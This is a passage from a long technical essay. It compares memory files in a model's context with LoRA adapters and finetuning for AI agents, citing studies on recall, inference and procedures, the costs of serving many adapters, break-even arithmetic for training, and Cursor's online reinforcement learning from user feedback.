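The puzzle experiment Lorica reports suggests that training helps on unfamiliar problems, but it compares a trained model with an untrained one. To find out whether weights could replace files, researchers have to compare putting material in a model's context window with training the model on the same material. Only a few groups have done this. Which method works better depends on whether the model has to repeat the material, draw conclusions from it or carry out a procedure.

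### Repeating the material

A file returns its contents word for word. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) points out that an adapter does not guarantee this, and adapters have trouble reproducing their sources faithfully. Systems that turn whole documents into adapters give a rough measure of how much is lost.

Training a separate adapter on every document is slow, so Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the weights of another network. It works in three steps:

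1. The base model reads a document once and passes the intermediate results from each of its layers to the hypernetwork.
2. In less than a second, the hypernetwork turns them into the A and B matrices of a LoRA adapter.
3. With the adapter attached, the base model answers questions without the document.

To train the hypernetwork, the researchers used a large collection of documents with generated questions. As in self-distillation, the adapted model had to match the answers that the base model gives with the text in its context, here by minimising the KL divergence between the two:

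loss = average over documents and questions of KL(p_base(answer | question, document), p_adapted(answer | question))

The first test used a sentence containing a four-digit number, hidden in filler text. The base model, Gemma-2-2b-it, has a context window of 8,000 tokens. Up to that length, reading the text and using the adapter both worked perfectly. Beyond it, reading mostly failed, while the adapter was still close to perfect at 40,000 tokens. However, the base model couldn't see the whole text at those lengths, and the hypernetwork had been trained on the same task with shorter documents. On ordinary encyclopedia passages, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score that the base model got by reading the passage.

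A much larger base model still loses some of the text. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork for the 284-billion-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash. The hypernetwork converts a document of up to 4,096 tokens into an adapter. Given the correct preceding text at each step, the model with the adapter predicts 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without it. An error rate of about one token in seven may be acceptable for recalling the gist of a meeting, but it would be too high for recalling a deployment flag. The developers had not yet tested these adapters on real tasks.

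In *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared text memory with weight updates over a series of events. The scripts were *Hamlet*, with the characters renamed, and a new story by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers gave an eight-billion-weight Llama model the earlier episodes in four ways. After each episode, they asked the model, as one of the characters, who it was, what had happened and how its relationships had changed. Each cell gives the model's score out of 100 on *Hamlet*, then on the new story.

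| Earlier episodes | Identity | Past events | Changed relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in context | 74.2 / 83.6 | 58.8 / 61.4 | 43.7 / 45.2 |
| Summary in context | 73.5 / 83.3 | 54.2 / 52.7 | 42.1 / 46.6 |
| LoRA training | 69.1 / 77.7 | 53.6 / 51.2 | 22.7 / 31.2 |
| Knowledge editing | 67.3 / 76.2 | 43.7 / 47.3 | 19.2 / 27.4 |

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agent memory, cites this benchmark as evidence that text memory outperforms weight updates. The results support that claim, since text scored higher in every category. But on past events, LoRA came within two points of the summary, which resembles a memory file more than a full transcript does. The gap was much larger on relationships, where the model had to draw a conclusion from a series of events.

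The survey also correctly says that forgetting grew as the story went on, but scores fell with text memory too, though most steeply with knowledge editing. Fan and colleagues tried weight updates on only one small model, and they seem to have trained their LoRA version on the unaltered episodes. Training on unaltered text had also worked poorly in the SEAL experiment, so a better weight update might have narrowed the gap.

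### Drawing conclusions

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) looked at inference more closely in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash facts about made-up things, so it couldn't already know the answers. One fact was "femp are more dangerous than glon." The test asked whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp, which anyone who understood the sentence could answer. The model did better with all 100 comparisons in its context than after finetuning on them, even though each comparison appeared in ten training examples.

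The gap was much wider with invented celebrities. A training sentence might introduce Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time", and the test would describe the director and offer four names. With all the sentences in context, the model was almost always right. After finetuning, its accuracy was near zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The training set also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the model had learned to choose one of those names whatever the description.

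A likely reason is that training raises the probability of each word given the words before it. It makes "glon" more likely after "femp are more dangerous than", but the loss doesn't include the probability of "femp" after a sentence about glon. A model with the fact in its context has access to both words when it answers and can relate them in either direction.

Another test required combining two facts. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. After finetuning, the model scored above chance, but it did far better with the facts in context.

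Lampinen and colleagues then improved the training data by having a model add inferences to it before finetuning. The model read each sentence and wrote rephrasings and reversals, such as "glon are less dangerous than femp". It also read the whole collection and wrote what followed from each document when combined with the others. Finetuning on the original facts and these inferences matched reading in context on the celebrity test and often beat it on the other tests.

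Weight updates can therefore outperform text memory on questions that require inference, but in these experiments a model first had to draw the conclusions from text, before anyone had asked a question. A hundred facts form 4,950 pairs, most of which will never matter, whereas a model that reads the facts when a question arrives only has to make the inference that question requires. Drawing conclusions in advance makes most sense for knowledge that stays the same and that people ask about often.

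Finetuning alone did somewhat better when the facts were related. One test used 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects, all described with invented words. The finetuned model could sometimes reverse a fact in this test, probably because related facts gave it another way to reach the answer. A codebase also has many related facts, while the `--drain-first` flag has few. Reading the articles in context still worked better on average, even though the model was given only an eighth of them because very long contexts confused it. Neither method did well when the training articles contained just one fact about a category.

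Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and Lampinen and colleagues tested no other model family. On some tests, including those that combined two facts, a smaller version did worse with the information in its context than after finetuning on it. This suggests that the advantage of text depends on how well a model uses its context, and newer models may gain more from text.

Document adapters show a similar weakness. In one set of tests, Charakorn and colleagues' adapter kept about 81% of the reading score on simple passage questions, but only 66% on questions that involve steps such as counting or calculating. It kept 91% on questions that apply background information to a new situation, so not every kind of reasoning suffers. The hypernetwork in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) beat earlier ones on questions that need one or several facts from a document, but it still scored below a model that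 could read the full text.

The main exception is in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection and puts the most relevant documents into the context window. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a version that trains an adapter for each document in advance, then loads the adapter instead of the text. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that this method beat ordinary RAG on several sets of questions that require combining facts, and that using the adapter and the text together did even better.

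However, the adapters had trained on generated questions and answers as well as the document. These may have included conclusions that were only implicit in the document, much like the inferences Lampinen and colleagues added. A fairer test would put the questions and answers into the context window too. The system also still needs retrieval, because it has to search for the right document before it can load an adapter.

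It is unclear whether a hypernetwork can match adapters trained separately. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) found that one hypernetwork produced less effective adapters than separate training did, but that hypernetwork received only the base model's internal state at the end of each document. Charakorn and colleagues' version uses the states for the whole document. On a sample of 100 passage questions, it kept 87% of the reading score, compared with 65% for an adapter trained for more than ten minutes on 100 generated questions per passage.

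### Carrying out a procedure

Lampinen and colleagues also tried a small experiment with an invented mathematical operation. Its rules turn 35^x into x^35 and sin(x) into meep(x), and they turn a product u × v into v × u plus the product of the two transformed parts. So 35^x × sin(x) becomes

sin(x) × 35^x + x^35 × meep(x)

The model saw only worked examples and had to apply the rules to new combinations. Giving it the examples as text in context worked better than finetuning when there were few of them. With more examples, the in-context score hardly changed, but the finetuned model kept improving. The researchers call these results preliminary. They suggest that the billing team's four rejected changes are too few to expect much from training, but a year of accepted changes might be enough.

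*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison on work closer to that of a real agent. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, on 109 tasks in four settings: fixing issues in a code repository, managing files through apps, measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory and repairing database queries. The agent was scored on each task before practising it, so its score depended on what it had learned from earlier tasks. It then attempted the task again several times to learn from it. The researchers repeated the experiment with the tasks in five different orders.

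With text memory, the agent reread complete earlier attempts, including the feedback it had received. The weight updates trained a LoRA adapter in one of two ways. With reinforcement learning, the agent made 16 attempts at a time, and training made attempts like those that scored above the group's average more likely. With self-distillation, the model learned to match a copy of itself that was given a successful attempt or, if there was none, the feedback. The table gives success rates in percent. Its text results are for the policy with the best average, which kept one successful attempt per task until the space was full.

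| Method | Code | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Earlier attempts in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Text memory produced an average gain of 20.6 points, compared with 8.2 for reinforcement learning. The two were about equal on the database, which had twice as many tasks as the other settings. As with the invented operation, weight updates may need more experience to match text memory.

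Self-distillation did far worse here than in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, where the model learned from expert solutions. Learning from its own attempts lowered the agent's score on the file tasks by 13 points. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that one cause is the teacher's extra information, which leaves it with less need to explore, and the student may learn to explore less too.

Adding reinforcement learning to the best text policy raised the average score by 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance in a single comparison. But it raised the average under all four text policies tested. The largest gain, 6.3 points, came with the policy that had scored lowest, which kept failed attempts as well as successful ones. Leaving out the failures would have raised that policy's score by almost as much, 5.9 points.

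Earlier attempts in context and reinforcement learning seem to have taught the agent different things. With earlier attempts in its context, the agent looked up much less about how its apps or the repository worked, but it also checked its work less. On the database, it increasingly submitted a query without running one first, much as hermes-agent ran less code when it had notes to follow. Reinforcement learning restored much of the checking but not the unnecessary lookups. In one task, the agent had to request each roommate's share of an electricity bill. With context alone, it succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts and rarely looked at the requests again after sending them. With reinforcement learning added, it reread them more often and succeeded every time. The researchers picked this task as an illustration, but checking also became more common across the four settings.

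These results favour text for knowledge of a particular workplace and suggest that weights suit working habits. However, the text consisted of complete past attempts rather than notes, and the longest series had only 44 tasks. Training also relied on automatic scoring and many parallel attempts, which few firms could arrange for ordinary work. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a contrary result by Fallah and colleagues, who found that weight updates beat context on a task that involved following instructions under adversarial conditions.

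### Record first, train later

If text works from the first example and training improves with repetition, an agent could use them in sequence. It would write each lesson down at once, check it against later experience, and train into the weights only what keeps proving right. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, recommends a similar division in its conceptual framework. In-context learning would handle quick adaptation and accumulate knowledge, while weight updates would make slower, more stable changes to the model's abilities.

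*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* similarly considers weights attractive for knowledge and skills that are stable, well tested and often used. By that standard, the reviewers' habit is a better candidate for weights than the flag, but only once the agent has seen it confirmed in many accepted changes. The reason to wait is that, as the survey warns, training can turn a passing remark or the agent's own mistake into lasting behaviour.

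Neuroscientists explain human memory in a similar way, with the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, one of Lampinen's co-authors, helped develop in the 1990s. A network that changes a lot after each event overwrites older knowledge, but one that changes only a little can't remember something that happened only once. According to the theory, the brain solves this problem with two systems. The hippocampus quickly stores individual episodes and keeps them separate. It later replays them, partly during sleep, and the neocortex learns gradually from many episodes mixed together, which lets it pick out what they have in common without losing what it knew. The analogy supports having a fast store and a slow one, but it doesn't suggest that the fast one should be text or that the slow one will make it unnecessary. People with severe damage to the hippocampus, for example,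 can keep much of their old knowledge and still be unable to form new memories of events.

Researchers have built the parts of this design in separate systems, but the checking step exists mainly for text. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent that judges its own attempts can save a lesson that is consistent but wrong. One remedy they report is to have other models decide which lessons to keep. A system called Skill-Pro verifies each new skill before adding it to its library.

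Other systems move text into weights. *MemVerse* (2025) periodically trains a small model to give the same answers that a search of its text memory would return. It keeps the text store and uses the small model to reach some of the contents faster. The agent in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* trains much sooner, when its working context reaches a set length. It turns what it has learned into questions and answers, updates a LoRA adapter and continues with the changed weights. If the limit is low, the frequent updates may lose important details. Raising it means that the prompt takes more compute to process and the summary is harder to write. At any limit, a lesson can enter the weights before it has been checked against later tasks.

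Hypernetworks could let a developer use a lesson in weights without moving it there permanently. *vSFT* (2026) notes that the developer can store and edit the lesson as text and generate the adapter only when the agent needs it. Other groups have extended the method from documents to code repositories and agent skills. An engineer could correct a flag in the file and have a new adapter almost immediately. The agent would no longer read the file, but the firm would have to keep it as the master copy. The adapter would still reproduce the file imperfectly.

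Text and weights can also be used together. On two of Charakorn and colleagues' three sets of long documents, the model did slightly better with both the adapter and the text than with the text alone. Fang and colleagues designed their system around the observation that no single kind of memory is best at all three of behaving consistently, recalling facts and recognising what it was never told. Their system checks the adapter's answers against stored notes. Such combinations need rules, such as which store to trust when the two disagree, and the October survey lists these as unsettled. If the adapter produces the old flag and the file contains the new one, the system should presumably use the file, but the same rule could replace a correct habit with outdated information.

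The system in *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* writes lessons down first and trains on them later, which comes closest to the full sequence among existing systems. A useful next experiment would be to train one copy of such an agent on every lesson and another only on lessons that had held up for several weeks. Deleting the text from both copies afterwards would show how much of it the weights had replaced.

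## The cost of training and serving separate weights for many customers

Even when a lesson can be trained well into the weights, both the training and running the changed model cost money. Running it may cost more than training it, because AI companies keep costs down by serving many customers from the same weights, which is harder when each customer has separate updates.

### Why providers share one copy of the weights

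A model first reads the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. To write each token, the GPU (the processor that runs the model) must fetch the weights from its memory. A 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits takes up 140 gigabytes, and a server that handles one request at a time moves all of it for every token. The server does so little arithmetic with each weight that it spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive.

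Providers avoid this waste by batching requests from many customers, so they fetch each weight once and use it for the whole batch. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found that for short texts, a decoding step, which generates one token for each request, took 11 milliseconds with one request and only 13 with 32.

A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, and each request needs one multiplication and one addition with it. The number of calculations per byte is therefore about the same as the number of requests that share the weights. According to *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026), an H100, a common data-centre GPU, can do about 295 calculations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. It uses about 0.3% of that capacity with one request and about 11% when 32 requests share the weights.

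Customers with different memory files can share a batch because the files change only the model's input, so the GPU can read one set of weights for the whole batch. If each customer has a separately trained model, the GPU must read a different set of weights for each customer and loses that saving.

### Serving many adapters on one base model

An adapter is much smaller than a model, but if the provider merges it into the base weights, each customer again needs a full-size copy of the model. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, tested this on a seven-billion-weight Llama model with one 80-gigabyte GPU. The GPU handled 2.04 requests a second with five merged copies and ran out of memory with 100. Keeping one copy and swapping adapters in and out between batches was slower, at 0.88 requests a second with five adapters and 0.25 with 100.

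Punica and S-LoRA instead keep the adapter separate from the base model while it runs. They use the fact that the output of an adapted layer is the sum of Wx, which needs only shared weights, and BAx, which needs only the customer's:

1. The adapters wait in the server's main memory, which is larger and cheaper than the GPU's.
2. When a request arrives, the server copies the customer's adapter to the GPU. Chen and colleagues put this at about two milliseconds, during which the GPU carries on with other requests.
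3. At each layer, the GPU calculates Wx for the whole batch in one operation.
4. A specialised routine calculates BAx for each customer and adds it to that customer's result.

With this method, Sheng and colleagues' system handled 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. The adapters were small (rank 8), and the simulated customers made most of their requests to a few popular ones. The rate stopped falling at around 100 adapters because a batch can include only a limited number of customers. The result shows that a provider can store thousands of adapters with little loss of speed, but it is weaker evidence about a batch in which nearly every request needs a different adapter.

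### What adapters cost in newer systems

In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that case with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. They kept the batch at 256 requests and raised the number of different adapters in it from 8 to 128. The time for each decoding step, and so the customer's wait for each token, more than doubled, from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds with a three-billion-weight model and from 35.7 to 80.0 with a seven-billion-weight one.

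Lanpouthakoun and colleagues also report that an eight-billion-weight Llama model generated 3,606 tokens a second on the same GPU without any adapters. It seems to have generated about half as many when requests were spread at random over 32 LoRA adapters, even though these adapters had a rank of only one. The researchers explain that adapters slow the model little during prefill, when the GPU has plenty of arithmetic to do. During decoding, though, the GPU does only about one calculation per byte of an adapter that a single request uses, however large the rest of the batch is.

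Lanpouthakoun and colleagues propose applying the adapter only while the model reads the prompt. With 512 adapters on a 70-billion-weight Llama model, this nearly doubled throughput compared with ordinary adapters. The adapter then affects the answer mainly through the prompt's key-value cache, much as a memory file does. On most of their benchmarks, scores differed by at most a few points, but Li and colleagues found larger losses with the same method. On school mathematics problems, a small Llama model solved 44.0% with its adapter always on and 35.9% with one trained for the prompt only.

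Some of the slowdown comes from immature software. Li and colleagues found that vLLM reserved enough GPU work for each adapter to handle the whole batch, so an adapter with ten requests got sixteen blocks of work when it needed one. Fixing this and retuning the routines raised throughput 2.3 to 2.4 times without skipping any of the adapters' calculations. Also switching some adapters off partway through an answer brought the improvement to 2.6 to 3.0 times, but lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points. The 128 adapters in these tests were copies of four, though the server treated them as separate.

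An adapter adds proportionally more to response time when the base model runs faster. Providers increasingly store weights in 8 or 4 bits, which speeds up the base model but not the separate adapter calculation. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) measured one rank-64 adapter on an eight-billion-weight model serving a single request. The adapter added 16% to the response time with 16-bit base weights, 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights. Merging the adapter into 8-bit or 4-bit weights would avoid this delay but could erase what the adapter learned, because small changes to a weight disappear when the result is rounded to one of a few values.

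Tran and Yu reduced the delay by running part of the adapter calculation while the GPU fetches the base weights. On one type of GPU, this cut the time per token for a single adapter by 12 to 24%. With 32 customers, it raised throughput by only 5 to 9% on most combinations of GPU and model, so it doesn't eliminate the slowdown from serving many adapters at once.

Adapters also compete for GPU memory. In *InfiniLoRA*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used eight GPUs to serve 256 adapters of 1.69 gigabytes each. When only a small fraction of the adapters fitted in GPU memory, at least one request in twenty waited hundreds of seconds for its first token, against a target of a quarter of a second. The server couldn't load a missing adapter until other requests finished and freed space. When the researchers moved the adapters to separate GPUs shared by several copies of the base model, the system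 handled three times as many requests on average within their time limits.

Assigning adapters to servers by size and demand can also reduce the number of GPUs needed. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that this method used up to 50% fewer GPUs than S-LoRA for the same work. When each adapter had a fixed server, some servers became overloaded.

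Punica's two-millisecond loading time applies only when the adapter is already in main memory. *Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025) notes that loading from disk is slow. The best production figure comes from image generation, where *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports an average of 4.4 seconds over 27,415 loads. That service took 24 to 39 seconds to make an image, so it could hide much of the delay, but a person waiting for a chat reply would notice it.

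Most of these results come from small open models on a few GPUs, and commercial providers publish little about their own systems. Across these tests, however, the number of different adapters in use at once matters more than the number stored.

### A small file with a large cache

The difference in size between a file and an adapter looks enormous on disk. Suppose the billing team's firm has an adapter of rank 16 on four matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 in each of a model's 80 layers. It contains

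80 × 4 × 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) ≈ 84 million numbers

which take up 168 megabytes at 16 bits. A memory file of 10,000 tokens takes about 40 kilobytes if a token averages four characters, so the adapter is about 4,200 times as large. The dimensions are illustrative, but they aren't extravagant. Chen, Ruan and colleagues list a rank-64 adapter for Llama3-70B at 1.05 gigabytes, which would be about 260 megabytes at rank 16.

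Storing such adapters on disk costs little. A million of them would need 168 terabytes, or about $3,400 a month at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte. Keeping them in main memory, ready for use, is harder. The best-equipped machine in Sheng and colleagues' tests had 670 gigabytes of main memory, enough for about 4,000 adapters, so a provider would need about 250 such machines to hold a million.

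A memory file can take up more space than an adapter once the model is running, because the GPU has to hold the key-value cache that the model computes from the file's 40 kilobytes of text. For Llama3-70B, Chen, Ruan and colleagues put this cache at 0.31 gigabytes per 1,024 tokens, so the 10,000-token file takes up about 3 gigabytes of GPU memory, nearly three times as much as the rank-64 adapter. The model also has to read the cache for each token it writes, so memory files slow down a batch too. In the Punica measurements, a decoding step with 32 requests took 13 milliseconds with short texts and 34 milliseconds with longer ones.

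Dan Biderman, a co-founder of the startup Engram, made this point to Sequoia Capital, saying that the cache for an encyclopedia article of a few tens of kilobytes could take 80 gigabytes, when the weights of a 70-billion-weight model take about 100 gigabytes. By Chen, Ruan and colleagues' figures, a 40-kilobyte article would need about 3 gigabytes. He seems to have exaggerated by a factor of ten or more, but he is right that the cache takes up far more space than the text it stores.

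Text compares better with adapters on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. An adapter may need separate matrices for every expert. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each layer, a rank-64 adapter takes up 6.18 gigabytes, about a tenth of the model's size, while the cache for the 10,000-token file takes up about 0.9 gigabytes. Chen, Ruan and colleagues calculate that 100 gigabytes of GPU memory can hold 95 adapters for Llama3-70B but only 16 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

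Developers can use smaller adapters. *Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) describes a system that serves several types of adapter most serving programs reject, including two that train only a few lists of numbers per layer for each customer. One GPU served 64 to 1,024 of these compact adapters at 1.5 to at least 2.5 times the request rate it reached when they were converted to LoRA. It is unclear whether so few numbers could store a firm's facts in addition to its preferences.

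### How many rereads pay for one training run

A file costs something every time the model reads it, while training costs a lot at the start. To compare them, it helps to express every cost as a number of tokens read at full price. Training pays for itself after N rereads, where

N = (p × T + E) / (c × F)

Here p is the price of a training token relative to a read token, T is the number of training tokens, and E is the cost of the rest of the update, such as testing. F is the length of the file, and c is the fraction of the full price that the provider charges for a reread.

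If a training token costs three times as much as a read token and the developer turns the 10,000-token file into 1 million training tokens, training costs as much as reading 3 million tokens, or 300 full-price rereads of the file. A ratio of 100 training tokens per file token is plausible, given that Lin and colleagues used 64 paraphrases for each trivia fact.

Prompt caching raises the number of rereads needed before training pays for itself. The provider saves the key-value cache for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins with exactly the same text, so the model doesn't have to process the file again. If a cached reread costs a tenth of the full price, the number rises to 3,000. The provider keeps the cache for a limited time, and after any edit to the file, the model has to reprocess everything from the edit onward.

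The price ratios are assumptions, not taken from a provider's price list. The result depends heavily on them and on which costs the developer counts. Another assumption is that a written token costs five times as much as a read one. The quiz has 1,000 questions with 1,000 read tokens each, and the agent test has 500 tasks with 20,000 read tokens each.

| Costs counted | Total (millions of read tokens) | Full-price rereads | Cached rereads |
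|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 100,000 tokens | 0.3 | 30 | 300 |
| Training on 1 million tokens | 3 | 300 | 3,000 |
| The same, plus a quiz | 4 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Training, plus writing the 1 million tokens | 8 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Training, writing and the agent test | 18 | 1,800 | 18,000 |

Testing can easily cost more than training, and a shorter lesson doesn't reduce the cost of testing. The note about `--drain-first` might be 40 tokens long, so training on it would take about 4,000 tokens and cost as much as reading 12,000. The quiz afterwards would cost about 80 times as much as the training. A developer would therefore want to collect many lessons before each update.

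A busy agent can reach several thousand rereads in a day because it calls the model at every step and each call includes the file. If 20 engineers at a firm each run ten 30-step sessions a day, the model rereads the file 6,000 times a day. At that rate, the firm would recover the cost of even the most expensive update in the table within three days. A private user who asks ten questions a day would need almost five years.

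The updates are also cheap for a firm. At an assumed price of $3 per million read tokens, each update in the table costs about $1 to $54, probably less than the time of the engineer supervising it. But at $54 each, a provider with a million private users would pay $54 million to update every user's weights once.

The calculation so far leaves out the extra cost of serving the adapter. Suppose each call writes 500 tokens, which cost as much as reading 2,500, and replacing a cached file with an adapter saves the equivalent of 1,000 read tokens. If the adapter makes writing 20% more expensive, half of that saving is lost and the break-even point doubles. If it makes writing more than 40% more expensive, training never pays for itself, however often the firm uses the agent. Some of the overheads that Li and colleagues and Tran and Yu measured are below 40%, and others are above it. Shorter answers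 or a longer file would favour the adapter.

When the interviewer asked whether caching already solves the problem of repeated reading, Engram's other co-founder, Jessy Lin, said it did "to some extent". She then argued that a model makes some connections only when the knowledge is in its weights, because nobody would think to search for them. If she is right, better answers might justify choosing weights even at a higher cost, but direct comparisons so far give her argument little support.

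### Paying again when the base model changes

A new base model's matrices may have different sizes, so an old adapter won't load. Even if the sizes match, the new weights represent things differently, and the old corrections no longer suit them. The firm has to train and test a new adapter, whereas with a memory file it only has to check that the new model still follows the text.

New models arrive often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that GPT-4 led Epoch's combined index of benchmark results for about a year. Since February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and a model has typically kept it for about seven weeks.

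A firm that always wanted the leading model would have about 35 working days to recover the cost of each adapter. It would need 86 cached rereads per working day to pay for the training alone, or about 370 if it also repeated the agent test for each adapter but reused its existing training data. The team of 20 engineers would easily reach that many, while the private user would fall far short.

Few firms would switch that often. The lead often passes between rival companies, and a new leader may be only slightly better at the firm's own work. But an adapter gives a firm a reason to delay even a worthwhile switch. If the base model improves substantially while the firm waits, the old model with the adapter may do worse than the new one with a memory file.

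A provider may also stop offering its customers separate weights. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that hadn't used it before. An email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* says that existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. They can use their fine-tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base model. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, so a lot of fine-tuning is unnecessary. This is a commercial decision, so it doesn't show that text can replace weight updates in general, but OpenAI's customers will soon have to rely more on text.

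Customers can sometimes keep using an adapter by moving to another host. Microsoft offered to continue training versions of GPT-4o after OpenAI stopped, and lists a retirement date of March 31, 2027 for deployments of the August 2024 version. An adapter can therefore last more than two years if its owner accepts an old model. A firm can run an open model for as long as it likes, but has to provide the servers.

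Hypernetworks like Charakorn and colleagues' could make replacing customers' adapters much cheaper. The provider would have to train a new hypernetwork for each base model, but it could spread that cost over all its customers and then generate each customer's adapter from that customer's files. The server would still have to run a different adapter for each customer.

### When weights are the cheaper choice

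Weights are most attractive for a large body of knowledge that rarely changes and that many people use. At 100 training tokens per token of text, the cost of training grows in proportion to the text, but the cost of testing may not. The same agent test that costs as much as 1,000 full-price rereads of the 10,000-token file costs as much as 10 full-price rereads of a 1-million-token handbook.

An agent would normally search a handbook for the relevant pages rather than reread all of it, so the fair comparison is with the tokens it reads for each question. Biderman claims that a trained model can answer some questions about a company in 100 tokens when a leading model that searches and rereads would use 100,000, but he gave no measurements.

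Suppose a firm has 10 million tokens of documents. Training on 1 billion tokens made from them would cost as much as reading 3 billion. If each question saved about 100,000 read tokens, the firm would recover the cost after 30,000 questions. A firm of 1,000 people who each asked ten questions a day would reach that number in three days. Even if prompt caching reduced the saving by nine-tenths, recovering the cost would take only a month. This assumes that all the questions are of the kind Biderman describes, that the trained model answers as well as one that reads the documents, and that the documents don't change much in the meantime.

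A very large customer can also avoid the cost of serving many adapters. If it has enough requests to fill its own batches, the provider can merge its adapter into a separate copy of the model and run that copy at full speed. Sheng and colleagues found merging was the fastest method with only one adapter. A small firm has to share a base model with others if its requests would leave such a copy idle most of the day.

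A shared update is cheaper still for each customer, because the provider trains and tests it once and can still batch everyone's requests together. Suppose an update costs as much as reading 10 billion tokens and reaches a million customers. Each customer's share is then the cost of reading 10,000 tokens, the same as reading the memory file once. For a skill that most customers need, separate adapters or files could hardly match that cost.

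But shared weights can't hold one firm's secrets or internal rules. A provider could compromise by training one adapter for each industry. Each batch would then contain fewer different adapters, but an industry's adapter could hold only what competing firms were willing to share.

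## Deployed systems: updating from use and undoing bad updates

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has run shared updates since at least 2025. It trains one set of weights on how its users respond and sends the new weights back to them within hours. Nearly all the figures on how well this works come from Cursor itself. Most other companies whose agents learn from use have stored the lessons as text. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had trained user feedback into the weights of a very popular model. Its account is the best available record of how such an update goes wrong and how a company reverses it.

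### Training on accepted suggestions

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts a developer's next edit every time the developer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the developer can press the Tab key to accept it or ignore it. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor learns what users think of the suggestions from whether they accept them.

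Cursor wanted to show fewer suggestions that nobody accepts. A better model would solve only part of the problem, because sometimes the developer's next step can't be predicted from the code and it is best to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, seems to have used a separate filter for this in 2022. A small statistical model scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and the editor hid any that scored below 15%.

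Cursor changed Tab's own weights instead, using reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If developers accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore show a suggestion only if it has at least a one-in-four chance of success. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of jumps to other places in the code.

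Training then makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely:

gradient of the average reward = average over outputs of (reward × gradient of log π(output | code))

Here π(output | code) is the probability the model assigns to an output given a piece of code. The formula is correct only if the outputs come from the model being trained. After an update, the suggestions Cursor has already collected come from an outdated model, so Cursor has to deploy the new model to users before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025, each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

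Jain reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. Developers therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and developers accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and they would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. The main benefit was fewer interruptions. This is useful, but it comes from a single behavior that suits nearly all users, so it is about the easiest kind of lesson to put into shared weights.

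### A new coding agent every five hours

In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor had extended the method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce the computer quite well, but it is much harder to reproduce the person who gives the instructions and judges the result. Training on real sessions avoids the problem. The loop works as follows:

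1. Users work with the current checkpoint (a saved set of weights), and the editor records how they respond.
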